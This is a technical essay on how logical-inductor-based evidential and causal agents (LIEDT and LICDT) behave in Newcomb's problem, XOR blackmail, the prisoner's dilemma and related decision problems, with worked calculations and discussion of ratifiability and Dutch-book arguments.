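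Garrabrant's agent for the 5 and 10 problem does the same thing when the payoff changes to

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

Taking the 10 instead of the 5 adds 0.005. Raising P_n(A_n = 5), the inductor's probability that the agent takes the 5, from 0 to 1 adds 0.1, twenty times as much. An agent that takes the 5 when this probability is 1 receives 0.105. But the probability is a known constant when the agent compares its options, so the agent converges to taking the 10 and receives about 0.010, plus about 0.001 from exploration if ε is 1%.

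Exploration does let both agents correctly estimate what they would get by unexpectedly taking one box. *Predictable Exploration*, a forum post on this difficulty, argues that exploration is informative only about acting unpredictably, while what matters in Newcomb's problem is the effect of acting predictably. One commenter described the problem in terms of "logical links" between the agent and whatever predicts it. Exploration cuts as many of these links as possible, and the agent treats any prediction that still matches its action as an effect of that action. Some of the links cut this way were useful to the agent, such as a partner's ability to foresee that it will cooperate.

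### Predictors that can foresee exploration

A perfect predictor knows the agent's action even when it comes from exploration. It fills the opaque box exactly when the agent takes one box, so the payoff is 10 − 1 = 9 for one box and 0 for both. When the agent explores, it now always finds the opaque box full if it takes one box and empty if it takes both, so LIEDT and LICDT both learn to take one box. They earn 9, apart from the rounds lost to exploration.

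That is an odd result for an agent modelled on causal decision theory. The contents are as fixed when LICDT chooses as they were with the equal predictor, so a textbook causal agent would take both boxes. LICDT takes one because it uses exploration as a randomised trial in which the contents of the box vary with the action. It doesn't need Neal's argument that it might be the predictor's simulation.

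Between these two cases there is a range of predictors, which the literature on these agents mostly passes over. The calculation for them here is original. Suppose the predictor learns the action with probability q and otherwise falls back on p_n, and that nothing tells the agent in advance which will happen. The expected payoffs are

- one box: 10 × [q + (1 − q) × p_n] − 1
- both boxes: 10 × (1 − q) × p_n.

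The terms in p_n cancel, and one box is ahead by

10q − 1.

So both agents take one box when 10q > 1, that is, when q exceeds 0.1. With a prize of $1 million and $1,000 in the transparent box, the threshold is 0.001.

The agents' earnings jump at that threshold. At q = 0.09 they take both boxes and earn a little under 0.05 a round, while at q = 0.11 they take one box and earn about 9. A reliable one-boxer earns about 9 at either value, because p_n is then close to 1 and the predictor expects one box whether or not it has seen the action. Only the agents' estimates change at the threshold, and these include the part of the prediction that depends on each individual action but not the part that depends on the agent's habits.

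High accuracy doesn't guarantee one-boxing either. A predictor might always know which action the agent prefers, and fill the box if that action is one-boxing, but be unable to tell when the agent will explore. With ε at 1%, this predictor is right about 99.5% of the time. If the agent prefers one box, the box is full, and exploratory two-boxing earns 10 instead of the usual 9. If the agent prefers both, the box is empty, and exploratory one-boxing earns −1 instead of the usual 0. Two-boxing earns 1 more in both cases, so the agents settle on it. They settle on one-boxing against a much less accurate predictor, which sees the action a fifth of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. That predictor is right only 60% of the time, but one-boxing against it is worth 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5, while two-boxing is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4.

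### A predictor weaker than the agent

Extra computing power appears to hurt the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem usually called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor is weak enough that the agent can work out exactly what it will do. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses this problem, quoting Gary Drescher on it and crediting Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model. Its agents are of the older proof-searching kind. They look for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and take the first action for which they find one.

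In the favourable case, the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches for proofs up to some length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false about numbers. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will predict one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. It finds no proof that any action yields $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor finds a proof that the agent will do this and fills the box.

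With the two systems swapped, the predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to a fixed length, and the agent searches Peano arithmetic for as long as it needs. The agent therefore has time to go through the predictor's entire search and see whether the box is full. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it finds no proof of either large payoff, proves that taking both yields $1,000, and takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty. Although the agent has more time than the predictor, its own axioms give it no grounds for trusting the predictor's axioms.

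*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) explains that the distinction between computing time and strength of axioms matters less for agents built on inductors, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. A weaker predictor is then one that runs the inductor only to an earlier stage g(n) < n. Its forecast is r_n = P_g(n)(A_n = 1), and it might fill the box in proportion to r_n, or only when r_n reaches a cutoff such as 95%.

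If g(n) is small enough, the agent can compute r_n by day n. With a box filled in proportion, it compares 10 × r_n − 1 for one box with 10 × r_n for both, and takes both. With the cutoff, it compares 9 with 10 if the box is full and −1 with 0 if it is empty, so it again takes both. The predictor is weak but still an inductor, so it learns from the agent's past choices. If the agent settles on taking both, the forecast converges to that choice, and the agent knows exactly how much is in a box that is empty or nearly so.

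Exploration can't help here either, because an earlier stage of the inductor is even less able than the current one to predict S_n. So when the agent takes one box by exploring, the predictor expected it to take two.

### The prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

The reasoning carries over to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 10. Each player then gets 9 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Suppose also that the other player imitates the agent by running the agent's own inductor and cooperating with probability p_n, the probability that the agent cooperates. The agent then expects 10 × p_n − 1 from cooperating and 10 × p_n from defecting, the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem with an equal predictor.

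If LIEDT begins by cooperating, it still defects occasionally to explore, and earns 10 instead of 9 because the imitator is still cooperating. LIEDT learns to defect, the imitator comes to predict this, and both end up defecting, even though the imitator would have matched any rate of cooperation that LIEDT kept up.

*Predictable Exploration* acknowledges that LIEDT and LICDT defect even against NicerBot, a more encouraging opponent. NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's chance of cooperating, so two NicerBots should gradually reach full cooperation. NicerBot rewards a reputation for cooperating, but LIEDT and LICDT defect because they take their current reputation as given.

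*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives the more general result that inductors of similar strength that play a game repeatedly converge to correlated equilibria of the single game. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on a common signal, but no player who knows their own assigned action could gain by switching to another. Defecting always yields 1 more in the prisoner's dilemma, so the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. The proof assumes that, in the limit, no player's own move changes the probabilities it gives to the other players' moves. For the imitator, this follows from the agent's knowledge of p_n. A commenter asked whether anyone had shown the assumption to hold in a non-trivial case, such as two perfectly symmetric players, but no answer appears on the page.

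The assumption fails when one side is much stronger. The post's example is a game of matching pennies in which the agent wants to avoid a match and the opponent can simulate the agent's preferred action but not its exploration. A match on heads is better for the agent than a match on tails. The equilibrium strategy would be to toss a coin, but the agent can surprise its opponent only when it explores, so it does best to play heads nearly always and accept the match.

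Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their hypothesis-testing agents can converge to any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome a given pair will reach, but it allows cooperation, which the analysis of LIEDT rules out.

### Is two-boxing a mistake here?

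A defender of two-boxing can say that these agents have done nothing wrong. In any round, the contents of the opaque box don't depend on the choice, the agent knows how much to expect in it, and taking both boxes yields 1 more. Neal, who takes this view of statistical predictors, treats the prisoner's dilemma as a similar case in which defecting is right. The equal predictor resembles Neal's statistical one, since its only information about the current choice is the agent's habits.

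A program that always took one box would earn about 9 a round from the same kind of predictor, while LIEDT earns 0.05. LIEDT would make 10 if it were given the same box, so its defender will answer that the other program is richer only because its box was fuller. But LIEDT could keep making 10 only for a while. An agent cannot reliably make a logical inductor mispredict it, so it can only occasionally earn 10 by taking both boxes when the forecast is that it will take one.

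What the two sides disagree about is what to hold fixed. Suppose an agent takes one box in a fraction p of rounds and the inductor has learned this. Its average payoff is

10p − p = 9p,

which is highest at p = 1. LIEDT never makes this comparison. It holds p_n at its current value and asks what taking one box would add, and the answer is −1. Both calculations are correct. The defender is right about each round considered alone, but somebody choosing which program to run should use the first calculation, because the predictor's forecast depends on the program. (The repair that abramdemski proposes has an early stage of the inductor choose a whole policy, while the forecast is still open.)

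The behavior of these agents also doesn't support the defender of two-boxing. LICDT takes one box against a perfect predictor, although the contents are just as fixed and the two boxes together still hold 1 more than the one box. If the argument from fixed contents were sound, this would be an error. The agents act as that argument recommends only when the predictor can't foresee their exploration, which neither side of the philosophical dispute regards as the deciding factor.

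In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) test an agent that does choose p. It keeps a set of hypotheses, some without probabilities, and picks the policy with the best worst case. Their Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, the probability p of one-boxing, and predicts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is its accuracy. One-boxing is optimal when α is above 0.55, and in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes the agent chose the optimal policy throughout. At α = 1 the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability exactly p, as LIEDT's equal predictor does, and the expected reward is 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p. LIEDT fails this same problem with 1 subtracted from the reward. The infra-Bayesian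 agent succeeds because it compares policies and lets the forecast vary with them. But Aryal and colleagues give it the full reward table and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn in this test and the worst-case rule makes little difference. LIEDT and LICDT have to learn what their actions earn, and their errors arise in that learning.

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* questions whether the weak-predictor problem is a fair test. Its worry is that a decision problem could be built to reward any theory, for instance by punishing everyone except an "alphabetical decision theorist", who takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The standard defence of Newcomb's problem is that the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how. The paper doubts that this defence covers a weak predictor, which can predict only agents whose algorithms are simple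 enough for it, so that how an agent decides matters too. The objection is reasonable for a single encounter but has less force in a long series, where an inductor can learn from the record that an agent takes one box without being able to follow its reasoning. In the limit, two agents with the same record find the same contents in the box, whatever their source code.

An agent can also one-box while accepting that the boxes' contents are already fixed. Unlike LIEDT and LICDT, an agent that met the same predictor repeatedly and cared about its later winnings could learn that taking one box today puts more money in tomorrow's box, which even a causal agent would count as a reason to do it. That reason is absent in the last round, or when the agent gives little weight to the future. Even a predictor with little computing power can often foresee such a last round, and will leave that box empty.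 Taking one box in the round before then gains the agent nothing either, and the same reasoning can extend to many earlier rounds.

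## XOR blackmail and why the causal and evidential agents agree

LICDT learned by exploration to take one box against a perfect predictor, which earned it 9 a round. In XOR blackmail, the same learning method leads it to pay, although a textbook causal agent refuses.

### The blackmail as a series of rounds

abramdemski has written a version of the problem for agents built on inductors. In each round there is a disaster with probability 0.01, and it costs the agent 2. The disasters are pseudorandom, so the inductor can't forecast them any better than that. A blackmailer can foresee both the disaster and how the agent would respond to a letter demanding a payment of 1. Let A_n = 1 if the agent would pay on receiving the letter, and A_n = 0 if it would refuse. As before, the letter comes when exactly one of disaster and payment holds.

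Once the letter has arrived, the agent treats its arrival as known. If the agent pays, there is no disaster and its payoff is −1. If it refuses, there is a disaster and its payoff is −2.

LICDT rates each response by the payoff it expects given that it explores and responds that way. The blackmailer foresees exploration, so exploring into payment always goes with no disaster, and exploring into refusal always goes with one. The agent keeps exploring into both responses in the rounds when it has a letter, and the inductor learns the results:

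E_n(U_n | A_n = 1 and S_n) → −1

E_n(U_n | A_n = 0 and S_n) → −2.

Once each estimate is off by less than 1/2, LICDT pays whenever it has a letter and isn't exploring. LIEDT leaves S_n out of its conditions, but this changes nothing, because deliberate payments and refusals have the same payoffs as exploratory ones. So LIEDT pays too. (The p-chicken rule can make both agents refuse, though for a bad reason.)

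Now compare the two policies, leaving exploration aside. An agent that always pays gets the letter in the 99% of rounds without a disaster, and averages

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01.

An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a disaster, and averages

0.01 × (−2) = −0.02.

Paying is about fifty times as expensive and doesn't prevent a single disaster.

Experience doesn't correct the mistake. An agent that pays gets a letter almost every round and loses 1 each time. If it refused consistently, the letters would nearly stop and it would lose nothing in 99% of rounds. But it compares paying with refusing only after it has a letter, so its calculation leaves out the rounds without letters. Among the rounds with letters, refusals have worse payoffs.

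### How good the blackmailer has to be

Let x be the probability of a disaster given the letter and payment, and y the probability of a disaster given the letter and refusal. The agent expects −1 − 2x from paying and −2y from refusing, so it pays when

y − x > 1/2.

With a payment of c and a disaster that costs d, the condition is y − x > c/d. A perfect blackmailer makes y = 1 and x = 0, which satisfies it easily.

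An equal predictor still knows whether there will be a disaster, but can forecast the agent's response only with the agent's own inductor. Let p_n be the inductor's probability that the agent pays. Suppose the blackmailer predicts payment with probability p_n, and sends the letter when exactly one of disaster and predicted payment holds. As in Newcomb's problem, the inductor's estimate of p_n is almost exact, and remains so after conditioning on an action. Given p_n, the agent's actual response reveals nothing more about the blackmailer's prediction, and therefore nothing about the disaster. Then x = y, paying looks worse by exactly 1, and both agents refuse.

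For example, suppose an agent refuses except when it explores, with ε at 1%. Then p_n is about 0.005, letters arrive in about 1.5% of rounds, and about two thirds of them come with a disaster. The letter is equally bad news whether the agent pays or refuses, so the agent expects −2.34 from paying and −1.34 from refusing. Treating the forecast as given therefore saves these agents about 1 a round here, though it loses them about 9 a round in Newcomb's problem.

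Many blackmailers would be better than an equal predictor without being perfect. Suppose the blackmailer forecasts each response correctly with probability R, including responses that come from exploration. Then

y = 0.01R / [0.01R + 0.99(1 − R)]

x = 0.01(1 − R) / [0.01(1 − R) + 0.99R].

The difference exceeds 1/2 only when R is above a threshold slightly higher than 99%. At 95% accuracy, y is about 16% and x is close to zero, so the agents refuse. Disasters are so rare that if an agent refuses and still gets a letter, the cause is more likely to be a mistaken forecast than a disaster.

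However, whether the agent pays depends heavily on the stakes. In the usual story the payment is $1,000 and the termites cost $1,000,000, so the agent pays if y − x is above 0.001. If one house in a hundred has termites, a blackmailer needs only about 51.3% accuracy for the agent to pay. So the simple rule that these agents pay a perfect blackmailer and refuse a fallible one holds for the equal predictor but not for fallible predictors in general.

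### Two agents with one set of answers

LIEDT and LICDT give the same answer in each of the four main cases:

| | Equal predictor | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both agents take two boxes | Both agents take one box |
| XOR blackmail | Both agents refuse | Both agents pay |

In the textbooks, an evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays the blackmailer, while a causal agent takes two boxes and refuses to pay. Here both agents act like the textbook causal agent against an equal predictor and like the textbook evidential agent against a perfect predictor. Someone choosing which program to run would want it to take one box and refuse to pay against either predictor, so both agents get only XOR blackmail right against an equal predictor and only Newcomb's problem right against a perfect one.

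abramdemski explains the left-hand column by what the agents know about themselves, and the right-hand column by how they learn about causes.

### An agent that knows its own policy

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Let K stand for the upstream factors, meaning everything the action A has no causal influence on, and C for the downstream factors, which it does influence. With u for the value of the outcome, the theories rate an action by

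- evidential: Σ_K Pr(K | A) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)
- causal: Σ_K Pr(K) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A).

The two theories differ only in that evidential decision theory uses Pr(K | A) where causal decision theory uses Pr(K). They can therefore disagree only if the action is evidence about something causally upstream of it, such as a prediction that somebody has already made.

An agent that already knows its own policy gets little or no such evidence. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* turns this observation into a theorem. (CDT and EDT are the usual abbreviations for causal and evidential decision theory.) It describes the decision problem with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent chooses a mixed strategy M, which assigns a probability to each action, and the action then follows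 from M. There are four assumptions:

1. The two theories receive the same network.
2. Every action has at least some small probability ε.
3. The agent knows M when it evaluates its actions, and still finds M acceptable. This is the ratifiability condition.
4. Nothing influences the action except through M. This is the implementability condition.

Under the fourth assumption, the action carries no further information about anything upstream once M is known, that is, Pr(K | A, M) = Pr(K | M). The two formulas then give the same ratings, so both theories allow the same mixed strategies. An agent following either theory takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

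The agent's self-knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent is sure of its action probabilities to within a small proportional error, its action can shift its beliefs about upstream factors only slightly, and the shift goes to zero as the error does. Agents built on inductors have this near-certainty about p_n.

The agent also does not need to know which action it will take. Suppose you are playing rock-paper-scissors against a friend who reasons exactly as well as you do. If you notice yourself leaning towards rock, you expect your friend to have noticed too, so you move away from it. You end up knowing only that you are equally likely to play each of the three moves, and your friend knows the same.

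The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in *The Logic of Decision* to make evidential agents act like causal ones where the two disagreed. An option is ratifiable if somebody who knew they were going to choose it would still rate it at least as highly as the alternatives. One-boxing fails this test against an ordinary predictor. If you knew you were going to take one box, you would think the million was probably there and see that taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more.

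Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of requiring ratifiability, because in some problems it forbids every action. In matching pennies against an opponent who tends to predict you, knowing that you will play heads is a reason to play tails, and vice versa. Allowing mixed strategies removes this difficulty, since playing heads or tails with equal probability is ratifiable. The objection also has less force against LIEDT, where ratifiability follows from the inductor's knowledge of its own probabilities rather than from an added rule.

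### Experiments that the predictor can foresee

A perfect predictor breaks the fourth assumption because it has foreseen and acted on the exploration that was supposed to make the action independent of everything upstream. Knowing M is then not enough to make the action independent of the prediction.

Forum posts call this pattern the "law of logical causality", which says that if learning of an event would change an agent's probability for its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that learned the opaque box was full would conclude that it was about to take one box, so it treats the contents as an effect of its choice. In XOR blackmail, an agent that had received the letter and then learned there was no disaster would conclude that it was about to pay, so it treats the disaster as an effect of its choice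 too.

Under the law, something can be correlated with an action without being an effect of it. In the smoking lesion case, an agent that knows its own policy can't predict its action better by learning about the lesion, so the lesion can remain a cause.

LICDT obeys this law because its experiments can't distinguish an effect of the action from something that predicted the action. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* makes the general point that the causes of an action will look like its effects to an agent that learns by experimenting.

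In XOR blackmail, LICDT makes an additional mistake by counting only the rounds with a letter. Across all rounds, disasters occur 1% of the time whether the agent would pay or refuse, so a trial that counted every round would correctly show that paying does nothing. Among rounds with a letter, the disaster rate is 0% when the agent pays and 100% when it refuses. The letter depends on both the disaster and the agent's response, so selecting rounds by the letter creates a correlation between them. Medical researchers who study only hospital patients face the same problem, because two unrelated conditions that both put people in hospital will look related among those patients. In Newcomb's problem, LICDT doesn't select rounds, and the prediction does vary with its action.

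A commenter on Part 1 raised a more basic objection to the law. If two copies of a deterministic agent are far apart but have the same information, their actions are perfectly correlated, so under the law each should treat the other's action as an effect of its own. But two events can't cause each other. The post's author replied that "causal" was meant to include logical causation, and that an agent should regard itself as controlling its perfect copy in this sense.

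Two LICDT agents that run the same inductor for the same number of steps would act on this view. They explore on the same rounds and in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9 for joint cooperation and 0 for joint defection, each would observe that it gets 9 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects, so both would cooperate. But no single causal diagram can describe both agents, since the arrows would have to run both ways. Each agent needs its own diagram, with itself as the cause. The law is therefore a rule for representing a decision, and we can learn little from it about what causes what.

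### Fair decision problems

The agents agree in these four cases, but they can disagree in other simple environments. Suppose action a pays 5 when the agent chooses it deliberately and 0 when exploration forces it, while action b always pays 3. LICDT judges actions only by their payoffs during exploration, so it values a at 0 and b at 3, and takes b. LIEDT could also settle on b, since an agent that usually takes b tries a only when exploring. But if LIEDT begins by choosing a, nearly all its evidence about a comes from deliberate choices that pay 5, so it keeps choosing a.

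abramdemski excludes such cases with a definition of a fair decision problem. The idea is that the environment may respond to how often an agent takes each action, but not to why. For any two agents A and B whose action probabilities tend to the same limits, a fair problem has

lim E_n(U_n(A_n) | A_n = a) = lim E_n(U_n(B_n) | B_n = a)

for every action a, and the limit for each agent stays the same when S_n is added to the condition. The definition also rules out rigged environments like the one that favours the alphabetical decision theorist. abramdemski did not expect this to be the best possible definition. One awkward feature is that it measures how likely each action is by the agent's own inductor.

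Suppose that small changes in the limiting action probabilities cause only small changes in the expected payoffs. The problem then has at least one equilibrium, which is a set of action probabilities that is a best response to the payoffs it produces. LIEDT and LICDT have the same equilibria because they estimate the same payoffs in a fair problem. If either agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at one of these equilibria.

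The agents may still settle at different equilibria, or not settle at all. For example, the payoff for going left or right might equal the inductor's probability that the agent would go that way. If the inductor assigns probability 0.9 to left, left pays 0.9 and right pays 0.1, so the agent goes left and confirms the prediction. A prediction of right can confirm itself in the same way. LIEDT might settle on left with one inductor and LICDT on right with another, although neither can do better by switching.

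The agreement theorem that abramdemski proves is much narrower. It covers only cases like the 5 and 10 problem, in which each action has a fixed payoff and no two payoffs are equal. The perfect-predictor cases qualify, because each choice of boxes and each response to a letter has a fixed payoff.

In some problems, such as Newcomb's problem with an equal predictor, the payoff depends only on the action and on the inductor's current probabilities for the actions. abramdemski conjectures that if the dependence on the probabilities is continuous, LIEDT can settle with some inductor on any mixed strategy that LICDT can settle on with some inductor, and vice versa. The left-or-right problem is consistent with the conjecture, which does not require the two agents to settle on the same strategy with the same inductor. abramdemski tried to prove the conjecture but did not succeed. The main obstacle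 is that nobody has a good description of when either agent converges or how well it then does.

### Are these the real theories?

abramdemski holds that LIEDT and LICDT follow the spirit of the evidential and causal theories and are not simply bad translations of them, and that the textbook contrast between the theories comes partly from testing them on different problems. Writers often specify a problem with a diagram of causes for the causal theory and a table of probabilities for the evidential theory, without checking that the two are compatible.

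In Newcomb's problem, the predictor bases the forecast on observations of the participant. If the participant knows the same facts, they may learn nothing more about the forecast from choosing one box. A program might know its own source code, which determines what it will do, but it can't find out its decision by running that code while deciding, because the run would never finish. The textbook argument relies on a correlation between two results of the same computation. Measuring the strength of that correlation requires an account of uncertainty about mathematics, and logical inductors don't always give the answer that the textbooks assume.

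This defence works well for LIEDT, which uses the standard evidential formula and takes two boxes from an equal predictor only because that predictor lacks the accuracy the usual argument requires. Against a perfect predictor, LIEDT gives the textbook evidential answer to both problems.

The defence is less convincing for LICDT. A textbook causal agent starts with a diagram in which the termites come before the letter, so it knows without exploring that paying won't remove them. LICDT has no such diagram and has to infer causes from experiments. When the blackmailer can foresee those experiments, LICDT reaches a conclusion that almost anyone would call a mistake about causation. It is better described as an agent that learns causes by exploring, and it matches causal decision theory only where exploration is a sound experiment.

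The same author later conceded much of this. A note added to *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* says that its framework cannot express XOR blackmail, and calls the problem a "counterexample-in-spirit". The author had expected to say that where agents can't learn a causal relation by experiment, there is no good account of what the relation is. In XOR blackmail, however, there seems to be a clear sense in which paying doesn't affect the disaster, and this notion of causality differs from anything these agents can learn. The author admits having no idea where it comes from or whether to trust it.

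abramdemski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, suggests putting the problem in a different category. In Newcomb's problem the predictor can run an exact copy of the agent in the situation it will really face. The blackmailer has to run a copy that sees a letter, in order to decide whether to send one, and often no real letter follows. An agent holding a letter should therefore either doubt that the letter is real or ask how it would want to respond to letters in general. On this view XOR blackmail belongs with counterfactual mugging, as a test of whether an agent is updateless, and the causal and evidential theories are both the wrong tools for it. This would explain why neither agent gets it right for a good reason. An equal predictor's letter gets the correct response, but only because the agents regard their own reputation as fixed.

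Isaacs and Levinstein instead cite XOR blackmail as support for the philosopher David Lewis's charge that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational", because an evidential agent pays to avoid bad news. They prefer a case of their own that has no predictor. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, John. In each of two rounds they show him a light, red for torture or green for no torture, that matches the coin 90% of the time. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red, and afterwards he forgets the round. He is certain that he always decides the same way. A red light means a 90% chance of torture if he doesn't pay, but it is weaker evidence if he does, because he might have rigged it in the earlier round. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay.

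Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change this verdict. If John already knows his policy, paying gives him little evidence about what he did in the other round. Ratifiability therefore protects an evidential agent from its predictions about itself, but a blackmailer who foresees every deviation it makes can still exploit it.

### Betting against a causal agent

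By 2021 abramdemski had argued that an agent's counterfactual expectations should not differ from its conditional ones, because an agent whose expectations do differ is open to a Dutch book. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* summarises the argument. A counterfactual expectation here is the payoff an agent expects it would get if it took an action, however it works that out, so the argument applies to causal theories of every kind.

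XOR blackmail can supply the numbers. Suppose a textbook causal agent has received the letter from a perfect blackmailer. It intends to refuse, but gives itself a 1% chance of paying. The probability of a disaster is then 99%. The agent thinks that paying wouldn't change this, so its counterfactual expectation for paying is

−1 − 2 × 0.99 = −2.98.

The agent's conditional expectation for paying is −1, because it knows there is no disaster whenever it pays after getting a letter. A bookmaker can exploit the gap.

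1. Before the decision, the bookmaker offers a contract for 0.01. If the agent pays the blackmailer, the contract yields the agent's payoff plus 2.98. If the agent refuses, it yields nothing.
2. The agent values the contract by its ordinary probabilities. There is a 1% chance that it will yield −1 + 2.98 = 1.98, so it is worth 0.0198, and the agent buys it.
3. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 0.005. When the agent considers paying the blackmailer, it now uses its counterfactual expectation of −2.98, which makes the contract worth nothing. When it considers refusing, the contract is void. So it sells in either case.

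The agent loses 0.005 whatever it does. The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks, and the agent learns nothing between the two offers. In general, the bookmaker can charge at most the probability of the action times the gap between the two expectations.

If the agent were certain to refuse, the contract would be worth nothing from the start and the argument would fail. abramdemski accepts this limit and uses XOR blackmail to illustrate it. A causal agent that always refuses and an evidential agent that always pays can both correctly predict the payoff of the action they take. They disagree only about the action each never takes, and bets on that action never settle.

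Another objection is that the 1% may come from exploration that overrides the agent's whole choice, including whether to sell the contract. In those rounds the agent would keep the contract and collect 1.98, which more than covers its small losses in the other rounds. The argument therefore works only if the agent still decides about the sale when exploration forces the payment. abramdemski replies that a decision theory should give good advice to any agent, including one that sometimes explores, and that causal decision theory recommends selling in every case.

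The argument is stronger when the agent is truly undecided. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one he predicts the traveller will choose. A causal agent settles on an even chance of each city, and thinks it has an even chance of escaping wherever it goes. As it chooses, it will pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives, since it values the bet at 1.5. Once it has chosen, it knows Death is in that city and will sell the bet for 0.5. It has again lost 0.5 for certain. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) also describe a single choice in which a causal agent loses money on average, and extend it to a series of choices in which the loss is certain.

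abramdemski gives an example without a bookmaker. In a rigged game of matching pennies, the opponent sees the agent's move before playing, so the agent always gets 0. After each loss, a causal agent that holds the opponent's move fixed thinks the other side of the coin would have won it 1. It therefore keeps expecting 1/2 from the next game, and would turn down a sure 1/4 in order to play. abramdemski's proposed principle is that nobody should be able to correct an agent's counterfactual expectations systematically. LICDT satisfies it here, since its exploratory moves also lose and teach it to expect 0.

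The bookmaker can't exploit LICDT in XOR blackmail either, because LICDT expects −1 from paying both causally and evidentially. But that expectation also leads it to pay the blackmailer 1 in nearly every round, while the textbook causal agent refuses and loses at most a small fraction of that to the bookmaker. So although the betting argument shows that a set of expectations is inconsistent, an agent with consistent expectations can still do far worse, as LICDT does here.

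*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also considers whether experience would bring a causal agent's two expectations together. Take Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the other. One hypothesis treats the contents as fixed and predicts that two-boxing always yields $1 more. A second predicts that one box yields $10 and both yield $1. The second hypothesis is right about every action the agent takes, so it should win. But if the agent takes one box, gets $10 and still mostly believes the first hypothesis, it concludes that two-boxing would have yielded $11, and any bet on the second hypothesis's prediction for two-boxing appears to have lost. An ordinary conditional bet would have been void, with the stake returned. The post leaves open whether a causal agent could hold on to the mistaken hypothesis forever.

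The post proposes that the agent calculate the two expectations separately, but that they agree in every situation the agent actually encounters. It does not simply adopt the evidential theory because of Troll Bridge, a problem in which an evidential agent's own reasoning leads it not to cross a bridge it could have crossed safely.

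## Predictors that detect or punish exploration

An agent that explores may take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule forces it to. Garrabrant warned that the two cases may also need different amounts of computing time and may not be equally easy to predict. Predictors and environments can react to the difference. A perfect predictor that checks how the agent would respond to a letter or a full box will sometimes find it exploring, and will act on what it finds. The troll in Troll Bridge goes further and harms the agent because it explored.

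### Transparent boxes and a ceiling on confidence

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the participant sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor puts it there only if the participant would take one box on seeing it. Textbook causal and evidential agents would both take two boxes, because they could see that this yields $1,000 more, so the predictor leaves the million out. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises it, Soares and Yudkowsky's case for taking one box is that behaviour is rational if it serves the agent well, and people who take one box fare better.

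Suppose an agent explores by p-chicken with ε at 1%, so that it does the opposite of what it expects whenever it is more than 99% sure what it will do. The predictor finds out how the agent would respond to a full box by running a copy of it whose deductive process reports that the box is full. In the long run, the real box is always empty.

1. Suppose the agent saw a full box in infinitely many rounds. It would take one box in all of them, since otherwise the predictor would have left the box empty.
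2. The inductor would learn this, so on seeing a full box it would eventually be more than 99% sure that the agent was about to take one box.
3. P-chicken would then make the agent take both.
4. The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, which contradicts the first step.

The agent therefore sees a full box only a finite number of times. After that, the predictor still checks in every round, and each time the copy takes both boxes because it is almost certain that it will take one. Nothing corrects the copy's confidence, because the agent has still taken one box nearly every time the box was really full.

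The predictor leaves the box empty whichever choice the agent prefers. When the box is empty, the agent normally takes both boxes and gets $1,000, but in about 1% of rounds p-chicken makes it take only the empty box and get nothing. It averages about $990 a round, while a reliable one-boxer gets $1 million.

Exploring with S_n seems to lead to the same result if the agent prices S_n after seeing the box. Under that rule, an exploring agent takes whichever action it least expects to take when exploring. It never takes both boxes when one of them is full, so it least expects that action and always chooses it when exploring. A full box is therefore a sign that the agent isn't exploring. But once the inductor learns this, the price of S_n falls below ε, which makes S_n true, and the agent explores after all.

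### Refusing to pay because it expects to pay

The ceiling on confidence happens to help in XOR blackmail. When LIEDT and LICDT act on their preferences, both pay a perfect blackmailer, but p-chicken can stop them if disasters are much rarer than ε. Like the predictor above, the blackmailer tests a copy of the agent, but in this case the copy sees a letter.

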